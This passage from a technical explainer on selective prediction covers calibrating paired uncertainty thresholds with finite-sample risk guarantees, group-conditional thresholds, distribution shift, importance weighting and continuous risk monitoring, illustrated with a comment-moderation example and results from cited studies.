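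Gogulapati suggests, without having tested it, that the fitting method was partly to blame. Most images have softmax outputs very close to 1, so even a modest weight on distance can reorder them. The pattern of errors fits this explanation. The combination did much worse than entropy among the most trusted images but only slightly worse at 90% coverage, where it accepted 286 errors and entropy accepted 281. A method that chose its weights by ranking quality, as HUQ does, could have given distance no weight.

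### Why clean data cannot show the value of an epistemic score

All of ShiftGuard's images came from CIFAR-10, so the network had trained on every class in the test set. Its most common errors, 133 of 708, were dogs classified as cats and cats classified as dogs. A distance score is meant for other cases, such as a damaged photograph or an animal outside the ten classes.

An experiment on clean data can show which ordinary images a distance threshold rejects, but not which unfamiliar ones it would catch. Gogulapati's code has an option to corrupt images, but this run did not use it, and the paper makes no claim about detecting a shift. The run also used a distance that ignores correlations between features. The experiment is evidence against adding this distance to improve error detection on familiar images, but it doesn't show whether a distance threshold would protect the system from unfamiliar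 ones.

The same problem affects the choice of thresholds. If the site uses clean labels to find the pair with the highest coverage, the search will tend to loosen τ_E until it rejects almost nothing, since few of the errors in the sample come from unfamiliar comments. A site that wants protection from new slang has to choose τ_E some other way.

### Fixing the epistemic threshold first

The percentile gate described earlier, which sets τ_E from recent unlabelled comments, solves this problem. The site then discards comments above τ_E from its labelled held-out set and tests values of τ_A on the rest, from strictest to loosest. Because τ_E does not depend on the labels, fixed-sequence testing can use the full δ, and the guarantee covers the comments that pass both thresholds.

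The gate's effect on coverage depends on which comments it rejects. In the running sample of 1,000 comments, fixed-sequence testing certified the threshold that accepted 700, with 20 errors. If distance is unrelated to errors, a gate that rejects 5% of comments leaves about 665 of those 700, with 19 errors. The site still passes the test, but coverage falls from 70% to about 66.5%.

Now suppose the gate removes 40 of the first 800 comments and 10 of those 40 are errors. The remaining 760 include 26 errors, and the test allows up to 27, so the site can certify 76% coverage, compared with 70% without the gate.

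The site must choose the percentile before it sees these results. If it tries the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles and keeps the best, each of the three sequences of tests can use only δ/3.

### The cost of searching pairs

A site with no prior reason to prefer one value of τ_E may want to search both thresholds. With 20 candidates for each, there are 400 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction tests each pair at δ/400. For a 5% target with δ = 0.05, the number of accepted examples needed without a single error rises from 59 to

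$$\frac{\ln(0.05/400)}{\ln(0.95)}\approx 175.2,\quad\text{or 176 after rounding up}$$

Every tenfold increase in the number of pairs adds about 45 examples to this figure. The cost is greater when the accepted predictions include some errors, as they nearly always do:

| Search | δ for each test | Accepted examples needed with no errors | Errors allowed among 700 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path through the grid | δ | 59 | 25 |
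| 20 paths, one for each τ_E | δ/20 | 117 | 19 |
| All 400 pairs | δ/400 | 176 | 15 |

A pair that accepted 700 comments with 20 errors would pass only in the first row.

Badshah and colleagues prove their bound for a fixed pair of thresholds, but their main algorithm tests every combination of observed scores at the full δ, without correcting for the number of pairs, and keeps the one with the highest coverage. The proof does not cover a pair chosen this way. They acknowledge that the search examines many pairs and also report a version with a Bonferroni correction.

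### Testing along a path

A path is a list of pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, such as one that starts with both thresholds strict and loosens them in turn. The site can use fixed-sequence testing along the path, testing each pair with the full δ, and the proof for a single score applies unchanged. The percentile gate is the special case where the path keeps τ_E fixed and loosens only τ_A.

However, the site can't certify pairs that are not on its path. A path that loosens both thresholds together will miss a good pair with a strict τ_E and a loose τ_A. If the site can't guess a good path in advance, it can use some of its labels to find one and the rest to test it.

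Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, developed a systematic version. For selective prediction it would work like this:

1. On one part of the labelled data, estimate the risk and coverage of every pair.
2. Keep the Pareto frontier, which consists of the pairs that no other pair beats on both risk and coverage.
3. Put these pairs in order, starting with the one most likely to be safe.
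4. Test them in that order on the other part of the data, at the full δ, until one fails.
5. Use the pair with the highest coverage among those that passed.

Pareto testing was also tried on a different problem with three thresholds, which controlled how much of a language model to skip to save computing time. The grid had 6,480 combinations, and the risk was the loss of accuracy compared with the full model. On all five text classification tasks, Pareto testing saved the most computation among the methods with a valid guarantee. One of the methods it beat also ordered the combinations by estimated safety, but didn't first remove those that needed at least as much computation as an equally safe alternative. Choosing combinations without a correction exceeded the limit on accuracy loss more often than the permitted 10% of the time.

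*Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) criticizes Pareto testing for mapping the entire frontier and then testing only a small part of it, which wastes effort when each setting takes a long time to evaluate. This inefficiency hardly matters for two rejection thresholds, since a computer can evaluate the whole grid from stored scores almost instantly. The more important drawback is that the labels used to find the path are no longer available for testing.

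### Cascades

A cascade also has two thresholds, but it accepts an input if either stage is confident enough. *BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that first answers a question alone. If this answer is too uncertain, the model retrieves relevant documents and answers again. The system rejects the question if the second answer is also too uncertain.

The procedure uses 40% of the calibration labels to choose a starting pair and the rest to test it at the full δ. If the starting pair fails, the procedure certifies nothing. When a pair passes, the procedure divides that pair's share of δ between two neighbours, one with a looser first threshold and one with a looser second threshold. In the default version, a pair d steps from the start can receive up to δ/(d + 1), so a pair nine steps away may still get a tenth of δ.

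These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with a 10% target and δ = 0.1, over 500 random splits:

| Method | Coverage | Average error rate | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search without correction | 81.2% | 10.2% | 40.2% |
| Bonferroni | 51.9% | 7.8% | 100% |
| BalanceRAG | 71.8% | 8.9% | 94.2% |

BalanceRAG recovered about two thirds of the coverage lost to the Bonferroni correction and still met the target in more than the required 90% of splits.

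Calibrating the pair jointly also worked better than calibrating each stage in turn. The stage-by-stage method gives each stage half of δ and requires each to meet the target by itself. On TriviaQA with the same model and target, it accepted an average of 1,553 correct answers, while joint calibration accepted 2,073. Joint calibration limits only the overall error rate, so a very accurate stage can offset one whose error rate is slightly above the target.

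However, a cascade does not always accept more than its better stage would alone. On TriviaQA, always retrieving documents and using one threshold gave 1,856 correct answers, fewer than the cascade. On SQuAD v2, another question-answering dataset, always retrieving gave 1,763 correct answers and the cascade gave 1,723, though the cascade retrieved documents less often.

Wang, Aniri and colleagues also extended LEC to cascades of two models. On CommonsenseQA with a 5% target, Qwen2.5-3B alone accepted 20.3% of questions, and adding LLaMA-3.1-8B as a second stage raised this to 33.9%. But LLaMA-3.1-8B alone accepted 33.4%, so almost all the gain came from the better model. When they calibrated the models separately, the cascade's risk exceeded its target. One likely reason is that the second model receives only the questions the first was unsure about, which tend to be harder than those used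 to set its threshold.

The theorem for cascades fails for the same reason as the theorem for a single model. If both stages use the same model and score, the cascade accepts any prediction whose score falls below the looser threshold. This is a single-threshold rule, so the counterexample to LEC applies.

### What one guarantee leaves out

A cap on R(τ_E, τ_A) limits the total error rate but doesn't determine how many errors each threshold removes. That number can depend on which threshold is applied first, even though the accepted comments are the same in either order. In the earlier example of 1,000 comments divided by softmax score and distance, the site accepts the 700 that were low on both, which had an error rate of 2%, and rejects the other 300, which contain 90 errors. Twenty of those errors are above both thresholds, so they are removed by whichever threshold is applied first. If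 the site applies the distance threshold first, each threshold removes 45 errors. If it applies the softmax threshold first, softmax removes 65 and distance removes 25.

To limit epistemic errors separately, a site must define and measure them. One definition is regret, which Paplhám and colleagues cap separately. An ordinary held-out set can't measure regret, because a single label shows whether the model was wrong but not whether a perfectly informed predictor would have been wrong too. A moderation site would need several raters to label each held-out comment.

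Once both risks are measurable, they can be tested together. Angelopoulos and colleagues compute a p-value for each risk and use the larger one, so a pair of thresholds passes only if it passes both tests. The δ assigned to the pair doesn't need to be split between the two risks, because a pair that is unsafe on either risk can pass only if it passes that risk's test by chance, which happens with probability at most that δ.

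They applied this to CIFAR-10 with a detector for unfamiliar images and a classifier that gives sets of possible labels. The detector could reject at most 5% of ordinary images, and the sets could miss the true label for at most 1% of accepted images. With 8,000 held-out images and δ = 0.1, the method controlled both risks at the required confidence. The detector also rejected more than 99% of shrunken images from ImageNet, a rate that could not be measured on ShiftGuard's clean test set. The guarantee covers the two limits but not this detection rate, which was only observed on that set of unfamiliar images.

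A second requirement can also be a minimum acceptance rate (coverage). Without one, a site could meet its risk target with a pair of thresholds that rejects nearly everything. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) jointly certifies a maximum selective risk and a minimum acceptance rate for pairs of thresholds chosen from a finite grid.

Each budget needs to be defined as carefully as it is tested. Jia and colleagues added a cap on how often their cascade retrieves documents. With Qwen2.5-3B, a 15% error target and a 50% retrieval cap, they report a retrieval rate of 47%, but this is the share of accepted answers that used retrieval. The model answered 38.6% of questions alone, so the system must have retrieved documents for the other 61.4%, including the questions it then rejected. The cap therefore did not hold total retrievals, which determine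 the resources used, to 50% of questions.

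## Whether the risk level holds for subgroups and changed conditions

Suppose 90% of a site's accepted comments come from group A, where 4% of the predictions are wrong, and 10% come from group B, where 14% are wrong. The selective risk is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14%, or 5%. If group B's share later rises to 40%, the risk becomes 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 14%, or 8%, even though the model, the threshold and each group's error rate haven't changed.

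The 5% guarantee applies only to new comments from the same source as the held-out set, so it doesn't cover this change. It also didn't hold for people in group B, whose error rate was already 14% before the change.

### Thresholds for each class

A single threshold can treat classes very unevenly. Examples from classes that are hard to tell apart get high uncertainty scores, so the system rejects most of them and answers mainly on the easy classes. *SCRIB* (Lin, Glass and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of sleep staging, where a classifier assigns each stretch of a brain recording to a stage of sleep. Stage N1 is hard to recognize but of great interest to doctors, and a threshold chosen to control the overall risk rejects it far more often than other stages.

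SCRIB lets the user set a target risk for each class. It gives each class its own cut-off and lists every class whose probability reaches its cut-off. If it lists more than one class, it rejects the input. SCRIB searches the held-out set for cut-offs that reject few inputs, with a penalty for each class whose observed risk is above its target. On several medical datasets, the class risks were usually within one percentage point of their targets.

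This search relies on observed risks, so it is as optimistically biased as the naive rule. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bound needs another held-out set, though they found the bias negligible in their experiments. Their inequality is also in the wrong direction, because it limits the chance that the observed risk is well above the true risk, whereas a user needs to limit the chance that it is well below.

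The class-specific risk in SCRIB is the error rate among accepted inputs that truly belong to a class. Someone reading a verdict of "toxic" needs the error rate among accepted predictions of "toxic", which can be very different. Suppose a site accepts 1,000 comments, 50 of them toxic. The classifier labels 45 of the toxic comments "toxic", along with 30 of the 950 harmless ones. The error rate is 10% (5 of 50) among toxic comments but 40% (30 of 75) among "toxic" verdicts.

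In *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"*, Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues (2022) set a separate softmax threshold for each predicted class. Their method uses a binomial test to require that rejected predictions not be correct significantly more than half the time. At a 5% significance level, at most 57 of 100 rejected predictions may be correct. This prevents the system from discarding many good predictions, but it doesn't limit the risk of the accepted ones. If a classifier were wrong 30% of the time at every score, the method would reject almost nothing and leave a selective risk of about 30%.

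### What group thresholds cost in labels

To cap the risk in each group, a site can calibrate a separate threshold on each group's comments. The groups might be predicted classes, languages or topics, as long as the system knows the group when a comment arrives. Each group then needs enough labels of its own. For a 5% target with δ = 0.05, that means at least 59 accepted examples per group, even if none is an error. If a group makes up 2% of accepted comments, a random sample needs about 2,950 accepted comments to include 59 from that group.

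If ten limits must all hold at once, a Bonferroni correction raises the minimum from 59 to 104 accepted examples per group. Pooling several groups under one threshold requires fewer labels and is safe if their error rates are similar at the same score, but it may be hard to tell from a small sample whether they are. For example, if the true error rate in group B were 14%, a sample of ten accepted comments from that group would contain no errors about 22% of the time.

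A site can also look for one threshold that is safe in every group. As with a pair of risks tested together, a threshold must pass every group's test, so the site doesn't need to divide δ among the groups. Using one threshold lowers coverage, because it must be strict enough for the worst group.

### A hierarchy of groups

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) combines separate thresholds with pooling. The method arranges groups in a tree, with all questions at the root, subject areas below it and levels of difficulty within each subject. Each node gets its own threshold from the exact bound, with δ divided by the number of nodes. A question starts at its most specific group. If that group has no certified threshold, or the question's score is above that threshold, the question moves up to the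 parent group.

The questions that reach a parent are harder than average because its children have already answered the easy ones. The method therefore calibrates each parent only on the questions its children did not answer.

Salem and colleagues tested three small language models on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 science questions, with a target of 10% and δ = 0.05. The questions have no subject labels, so the only real groups were easy, medium and hard. These are averages over 500 random splits, with error rates among accepted answers in brackets:

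| Model | One threshold | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% accepted (7.0%) | 47.8% accepted (1.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% accepted (6.7%) | 47.5% accepted (2.0%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% accepted (5.4%) | 8.4% accepted (2.5%) |

With the single threshold, the error rate exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of splits, about twice what δ allows. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but the exact bound is valid at any sample size. The excess more likely arose because they tested 100 thresholds at the full δ, without correcting for multiple tests, and took the loosest that passed, and because they measured errors on a finite test set. The hierarchy searches for thresholds the same way within each node, so its theorem has the same gap as the other uncorrected searches.

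In the next experiment, the calibration set had equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, but half of the test questions were hard and only 17% were easy. With the single threshold, the error rate now exceeded 10% in 47% of splits for Qwen and 32% for Llama. With separate thresholds for the three groups, without a hierarchy, it never exceeded 10% for either model. For Gemma, whose scores ranked errors poorly, it exceeded 10% in 15% of splits with the single threshold and 11% with separate thresholds.

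The difficulty groups came from the model's own uncertainty score, which might have made the single threshold look worse. When Salem and colleagues used another model's score instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of splits, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds.

Most of the hierarchy's advantage came from answering fewer questions. Salem and colleagues tightened the single threshold until it accepted as many questions as the hierarchy, then measured how often the worst-off group's error rate exceeded 10%. For Qwen and Llama, this happened in only 1% to 2% of splits with either method, even when the mix changed. For Gemma under the changed mix, the hierarchy did somewhat better, at 5.4% versus 8.6%. Because the groups were ranges of the score, a single threshold on that score already rejected hard questions first. Groups based on language or topic might benefit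 more from separate thresholds.

Moving up to a parent also weakens the protection for each group. Hard questions that reach the root are mixed with the remaining questions from the easy and medium groups, and the root's threshold limits only the average error rate of that mixture. The error rate among the hard questions could be higher.

### Cases on which experts disagree

Sometimes the group that needs protection cannot be identified at the time of the decision. In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) studied a model that checks the surgeon's view during gallbladder surgery. Before clipping anything, surgeons should expose the anatomy clearly enough to avoid cutting the bile duct. The model uses the video either to confirm that the view is sufficient or to flag it for the surgeon to verify. Three experts rated each video, and the majority rating determined whether the view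 counted as sufficient.

In the training data, 495 videos were insufficient by this standard, but one of the three experts had approved 135 of them. Xiang and colleagues call such videos disputed. A standard threshold, set to confirm at most 10% of insufficient videos on average, confirmed 25 of the 238 insufficient videos in the test set (10.5%). It confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed videos (21%) and 17 of the 199 others (9%).

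A more accurate model can make this imbalance worse because it gives high scores to videos that many experts would approve, including the disputed ones. If the overall rate of false confirmations is fixed, a lower rate among clearly insufficient videos allows a higher rate among disputed ones. With the training set's share of disputed videos, halving the rate among clearly insufficient videos from 6% to 3% raises the rate among disputed videos from 21% to 29%.

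Xiang and colleagues therefore looked for one threshold that met the 10% limit for all insufficient videos, for disputed ones, and for each of six groups defined by equipment vendor or country. They also limited confirmations made before the view became sufficient. They tested thresholds from strictest to loosest, requiring each to pass every test at δ = 0.1. The system needs the experts' votes only for calibration, since every new video gets the same threshold. Each group needs at least 22 calibration videos for a 10% limit, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%, so the 135 disputed videos were too few for a 1% limit.

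On the test set, the certified threshold confirmed 2 of the 39 disputed videos. The upper bound on the true rate is 15%, so the sample is too small to show that the limit held. The protection extended to groups missing from calibration. When Xiang and colleagues left out each vendor or country in turn, the certified rule confirmed 5% of the disputed videos in the missing groups, compared with 21% under standard calibration. However, the share of sufficient videos confirmed in time fell sharply, from 35% to 10%.

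These limits also differ from selective risk because they cap the share of insufficient videos that the system confirms, rather than the share of confirmations that are wrong. With the certified threshold, 7 of the 15 confirmations on the test set were wrong. Xiang and colleagues tried to limit errors among confirmations directly, but they could not certify any threshold on the training videos, even at a 30% limit.

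### Three ways the data can change

The effect of a change on the selective risk, and the remedy, depend on what has changed:

- **Changed inputs (covariate shift).** Different comments arrive, but any given comment has the same probability of each label as before. The opening example is of this type if the system can see which group a comment comes from.
- **Changed class frequencies (label shift).** Toxic comments become rarer or more common, but toxic comments look the same as before, and so do harmless ones.
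- **A changed relation between input and label (concept shift).** The same comment now gets a different label, perhaps because the site has tightened its guidelines or a word has become an insult.

In the surgical study, sufficient videos made up 29% of the training set but only 21% of the test set. Under the standard threshold, 68% of confirmations were right on the training videos and 54% on the test videos. The change in class frequencies accounts for most of this drop, because it alone would have reduced the figure to 57% if the threshold had confirmed the same share of each class as before. Limits within a true class, such as the limit for disputed videos, don't depend on how common the class is.

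A site can correct for new class frequencies by weighting each held-out example by its class's new frequency divided by its old one. If the share of toxic comments falls from 9.6% on Wikipedia to 2.5% on news sites, as in the benchmark by Kivlichan and colleagues, each toxic example gets a weight of 0.26 and each harmless one 1.08. A comment with a 50% chance of being toxic under the old frequencies has a 19% chance under the new ones. The correction fails if toxic comments on news sites differ from those on Wikipedia, which is quite likely.

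### Weighting the held-out errors

For changed inputs, the site can give each held-out example a weight based on how much more common such inputs have become. Let p(x) be the old probability of input x and q(x) the new one, and let w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The new rate of accepted errors, as a share of all inputs, is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,r(x)\,\mathbf 1\{u(x)\le\tau\}=\sum_x p(x)\,w(x)\,r(x)\,\mathbf 1\{u(x)\le\tau\}$$

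where r(x) is the conditional risk, as before. The right side is an average over the old distribution, so the held-out set can estimate it. Dividing by the new coverage, which has the same form without r(x), gives an estimate of the new selective risk:

$$\hat R_w(\tau)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,u_i\le\tau} w_i\,e_i}{\sum_{i:\,u_i\le\tau} w_i}$$

where e_i is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Suppose the held-out set in the opening example has 1,000 accepted comments, of which 900 are from group A with 36 errors and 100 are from group B with 14. When the shares change to 60% and 40%, the weights are 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 for A and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for B. The weighted errors add up to 24 + 56 = 80 and the weights to 1,000, so the estimate is 8%. No one had to label any new comments.

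The estimate is less precise than an ordinary one because it relies heavily on the 100 comments from group B. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1{,}000^2}{900\times\frac49+100\times16}=500$$

By this measure, the 1,000 weighted labels are equivalent to 500 unweighted ones. The actual loss of precision is greater here because errors vary most among the comments with large weights. The standard error rises from 0.7 to about 1.5 percentage points, roughly what 340 unweighted labels would give at an 8% risk.

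Weights on comments that the system rejects have no direct effect on the selective risk. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) simulated how many labels a certificate needs under changed inputs. In one family of simulations, this number had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a measure based on the weights of accepted inputs, and a correlation of only 0.03 with the effective sample size over all inputs.

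The exact binomial bound doesn't apply to weighted errors. If the weights are known and have a known maximum, a site can still use the bound by randomly keeping each example with probability equal to its weight divided by the maximum. In the example, this keeps all 100 comments from group B and about 150 of the 900 from group A. The smaller sample has the new mix, so the exact bound is valid, but the site loses three quarters of its labels. Liu and colleagues instead keep all the data and apply a bound for averages to the weighted linear loss.

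Other methods provide guarantees that hold on average. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* extends its bounds to weighted losses, but Aldirawi and colleagues found that the error term grows in proportion to the largest weight. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) computes a non-negative number E for each new input such that the average of E × loss is at most 1. The system accepts an input only if E is at least 1/α, so the loss on an accepted input is at most α × E × loss. The total loss on accepted inputs, divided by the number of all inputs, is therefore at most α on average. This does not bound the selective risk, which is the average loss among accepted inputs only.

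### Unknown weights and missing overlap

In practice, a site has to estimate the weights by comparing old inputs with new unlabelled ones. This is easy for two visible groups but difficult for free text, where almost no comment occurs twice. Liu and colleagues studied certificates for both a maximum risk and a minimum coverage. They proved that a method that knows only a maximum for the weights cannot keep its guarantee under every shift within that maximum and also reliably find a threshold whenever a comfortably safe one exists, no matter how much data it has.

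The practical method assumes that inputs fall into a fixed number of cells and that the weight is constant within each cell. It estimates each cell's weight from unlabelled data and adds a margin for estimation error. The method certified a threshold in 8 of 1,024 simulated settings, while a version that knew the true weights did so in 583. Neither version broke its limits. On a real transfer from SQuAD to NewsQA, two question-answering datasets, the method certified no threshold.

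Weighting fails for new inputs that have no counterpart in the old data. For these inputs, the ratio q(x)/p(x) has a zero denominator, and the held-out set has no examples to reweight. Suppose 10% of accepted comments now contain slang that never occurred in the held-out set, and the other 90% still have a 5% error rate. The overall risk could be anywhere from 4.5% to 14.5%, and only new labels can narrow that range.

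A few hundred new labels may be more useful than a large old dataset. Salem and colleagues compared the two when moving Llama from MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, to ARC Challenge. A threshold from the old dataset accepted 28.8% of the new questions, and weighting raised this to 37.8%. With only new labels, the system accepted nothing after 25 labels, because a 10% error target requires at least 29 accepted answers even if none are wrong. It accepted 27.7% after 50 labels, 55.9% after 100 and 70.4% after 500. Combining 500 new labels with the old data gave 41.7%. The comparison covers only acceptance, so it doesn't show which strategies kept errors below 10%.

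Weighting also cannot correct for a change in how labels depend on inputs, because the derivation uses the same r(x) for old and new data. If a site redefines toxicity but receives the same mix of comments as before, every weight is 1 and the weighted estimate equals the old one, no matter how many labels have changed.

Changing the system itself can have a similar effect. Salem and colleagues took a threshold calibrated with Qwen's usual prompt and changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning. The error rate among accepted answers rose from 7.3% to 20.3%, even though the questions and their correct answers were the same. Recalibrating on examples with the new prompt reduced the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of answers accepted fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. A more formally worded prompt didn't require recalibration, as the error rate with the original threshold was 7.8%.

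### Coverage moves too

A threshold that accepted 80% of held-out inputs may accept a very different share of new ones. *CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) studies videos of pairs of vesicles, tiny bubbles with a fatty membrane. The model has to decide whether a thin neck still connects the two. In one set of simulated videos, evidence of a connection comes and goes, and in another it appears only briefly. Jhawar and colleagues trained models and set thresholds on one set, aiming to accept 80% of inputs, and tested them on the other.

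They compared several scores, including the margin by which one explanation of the video fits better than the other. Another came from a deep ensemble. The last column shows the error rate when they reset the threshold to accept exactly 80% of the new videos:

| Score | Transfer | Coverage | Selective risk | Risk at exactly 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Intermittent to brief | 58.62% | 4.85% | 10.31% |
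| Margin | Brief to intermittent | 88.25% | 16.64% | 13.33% |
| Deep ensemble | Intermittent to brief | 72.08% | 12.55% | 15.26% |
| Deep ensemble | Brief to intermittent | 72.92% | 15.02% | 16.56% |

With the margin score, the same procedure accepted too few videos in one direction and too many in the other. The scores were distributed differently in the new videos, so the same threshold rejected a different share of them. The risk of 4.85% is low partly because coverage was low. At 80% coverage, the risk would have been 10.31%.

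A site can see a change in coverage as soon as new scores arrive, without labels, and can move the threshold to restore the old coverage. This keeps the moderators' workload steady but doesn't restore the old risk. When Jhawar and colleagues tested both scores on videos like those used for training, the risk at 80% coverage was about 3.8%. After the transfers, it was between 10% and 17% at the same coverage.

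Stable coverage doesn't mean the risk level still holds, either. If a site changes its guidelines but the comments stay the same, the scores and coverage won't change, even though some of the correct labels may have.

### What an epistemic threshold protects against

Users often add a threshold on epistemic uncertainty to protect against distribution shift. This threshold can reject unfamiliar inputs, as distance scores did for some new image classes in earlier experiments. But the target risk is controlled using held-out labels, which don't measure the error rate on unfamiliar inputs that pass the threshold.

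Take a site that sets τ_E and τ_A to accept 80% of ordinary comments, with a 4% error rate among them. New slang then appears in 10% of comments. If τ_E rejects 80% of the slang, up to 2% of all comments are slang that the system accepts. In the worst case, every prediction on these is wrong, and the selective risk is

$$\frac{0.72\times0.04+0.02}{0.72+0.02}\approx6.6\%$$

where 0.72 is the share of all comments that are ordinary and accepted. If τ_E rejects only 30% of the slang, the worst case is 12.5%. The held-out set can't show which rejection rate is closer to the truth, because it contains none of this slang. A test on some other unfamiliar material, such as comments in a foreign language, would measure how well the threshold rejects that material.

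The *CHASE* experiment gives some direct evidence from a deep ensemble, which Jhawar and colleagues class as a method for estimating epistemic uncertainty. After the transfers, the ensemble accepted fewer videos than intended, about 72% instead of 80%. Rejection helped, since the ensemble would have been wrong on about 22% of videos without it, but the error rates among accepted videos were still 12.55% and 15.02%. The experiment covered only simulated videos and one kind of ensemble, but it shows that rejecting more inputs after a shift may not keep the risk at its earlier level. HUQ's gains over single scores also tended to be smaller where the training and test texts differed more.

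A threshold on epistemic uncertainty does not protect against changes in how familiar comments are labeled, because these comments are no farther from the training data than before. It also gives little protection against a change in class frequencies or in the mix of familiar groups.

A threshold that rejects inputs far from the old data is more reliable when used with weighting. It can limit acceptance to regions where old and new inputs overlap, so the remaining weights are smaller and the held-out set has examples to represent most of the accepted inputs. The site still has to estimate the weights and assume that labels in these regions follow the same pattern as before.

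### Labelling a sample of accepted cases

Moderators already label the comments whose predictions were rejected, but those labels don't show how often accepted predictions are wrong. To measure that, the site also has to send moderators a random sample of the comments whose predictions were accepted. User complaints are a poor substitute because people may complain about a deleted comment but never notice a toxic one that stayed up.

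Suppose moderators check 200 randomly chosen accepted comments from last week. If they find four errors, the exact 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 4.5%, which supports a 5% target, but with five errors the bound is slightly above 5%. This check requires no assumption about how last week's comments differ from the held-out set, but its result applies only to last week.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of check into an automatic system. The system labels a random sample from a window of recent inputs and computes an upper bound on the average loss in that window. The bound is valid for all the checks together. If the bound is within the target, the system continues and may make adjustments that need few resources. Otherwise, it stops giving unchecked predictions and prepares to retrain the model or return to an earlier version.

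The system decides how many labels to request based partly on signals that don't require labels, such as changes in the network's features or average confidence. Lamaakal and colleagues report almost no periods of unsafe operation, with moderate overhead, on two image benchmarks and a simulated data stream.

The average risk over a window takes time to reflect a sudden change. If the risk jumps from 3% to 20%, the average exceeds 5% only when about 12% of the cases in the window come from after the jump. A shorter window reflects the change sooner but contains fewer cases to sample.

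Late labels add a further delay. If labels arrive a month late, the site can only estimate the risk as of a month ago and has to rely on signs in unlabelled data for anything more recent. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) addresses monitoring in this situation and points out that many changes in the data are harmless and should not trigger costly action.

### Monitoring without too many false alarms

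Repeating an ordinary test every week soon produces false alarms. If the true risk is exactly at the target and the site runs an independent test at the 5% level each week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 93%. A valid monitoring method must control the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often someone checks the results.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, do this by treating the test as a series of bets against the claim that the system is safe. The wealth starts at 1 and changes with each new label:

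$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i\,(e_i-\alpha)\big)$$

For selective risk, e_i is the loss on the i-th labelled accepted prediction. The stake λ_i must be non-negative and small enough that the wealth never becomes negative. It may depend on earlier results but not on the current one. The site raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ.

With a 5% target and a stake of 2, each error multiplies the wealth by 2.9 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.9. If the true risk is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the wealth does not grow on average. If the risk never exceeds 5%, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the site checks it after every label. This bound doesn't depend on how the comments change, because it concerns only the errors.

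Large increases in risk are much easier to detect than small ones. With the best fixed stake for each case, the wealth would take about 43 labels to reach 20 if the risk rose to 15%, and about 370 if it rose to 8%, as in the opening example. With a badly chosen stake, the test can miss a violation altogether. For example, at a stake of 2 the wealth usually shrinks when the risk is 8%. A long safe period can also reduce the wealth so far that a later increase in risk takes much longer to detect, unless the method lowers its stake while the results are good.

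Other methods monitor the average risk since launch. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes an approach by Podkopaev and Ramdas that computes a lower bound on this average, valid at all times, and compares it with the original risk. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the average has risen too far above its original level. This average can hide a recent problem. If a system is wrong on 4% of its first 10,000 accepted comments and 12% of those after that, the average exceeds 5% only after about 1,430 comments at the higher error rate.

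The risk may exceed the target even when no alarm is raised, because the site may have too few labels to detect a violation. Timans and colleagues limit false alarms over time for each threshold separately, so a site that monitors 20 thresholds and switches to whichever looks best needs a further correction.

### Recalibration

After an alarm, the site can reject everything, tighten the threshold or choose a new one from fresh labels. Tightening is quick, but it can raise the selective risk if the model makes some of the new errors with high confidence. To choose a new threshold with a guarantee, the site needs a labeled random sample from the new conditions, including comments that the old threshold would have rejected.

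The labels that triggered the alarm are a poor basis for this choice. They come only from accepted comments, and the site stopped collecting them after an unusually bad run. The older labels may also date from before the change. If class frequencies or the mix of groups have changed, the site may be able to reuse old labels by weighting them. If the guidelines have changed, moderators have to relabel old comments under the new rules.

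Wrong labels also matter, especially when the target is low. Salem and colleagues reversed a random 10% of the correctness labels used for calibration, and Qwen's acceptance rate fell from 84.9% to 8.5%. With that many labels reversed, even a set of accepted answers with a true error rate of 2% would appear to have 11.6% errors, above the 10% target. Random mistakes made the system reject too many answers. Moderators who tend to agree with the classifier would instead hide errors and make a threshold look safer than it is.

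Each recalibration is also another chance to choose an unsafe threshold. With twelve independent recalibrations a year at δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one threshold has a risk above the target could be as high as 46%. To keep the yearly chance at or below 5%, the site can divide δ by twelve, which raises the minimum number of accepted examples for a 5% risk target from 59 to 107.

Some shifts result from the system's own success. Timans and colleagues cite the argument that an effective model should change the world it acts on. On a moderation site, users may learn which spellings get past the classifier and use them more often. A new threshold can then go out of date for the same reason as the last one, so the site has to keep labelling accepted comments after each recalibration.
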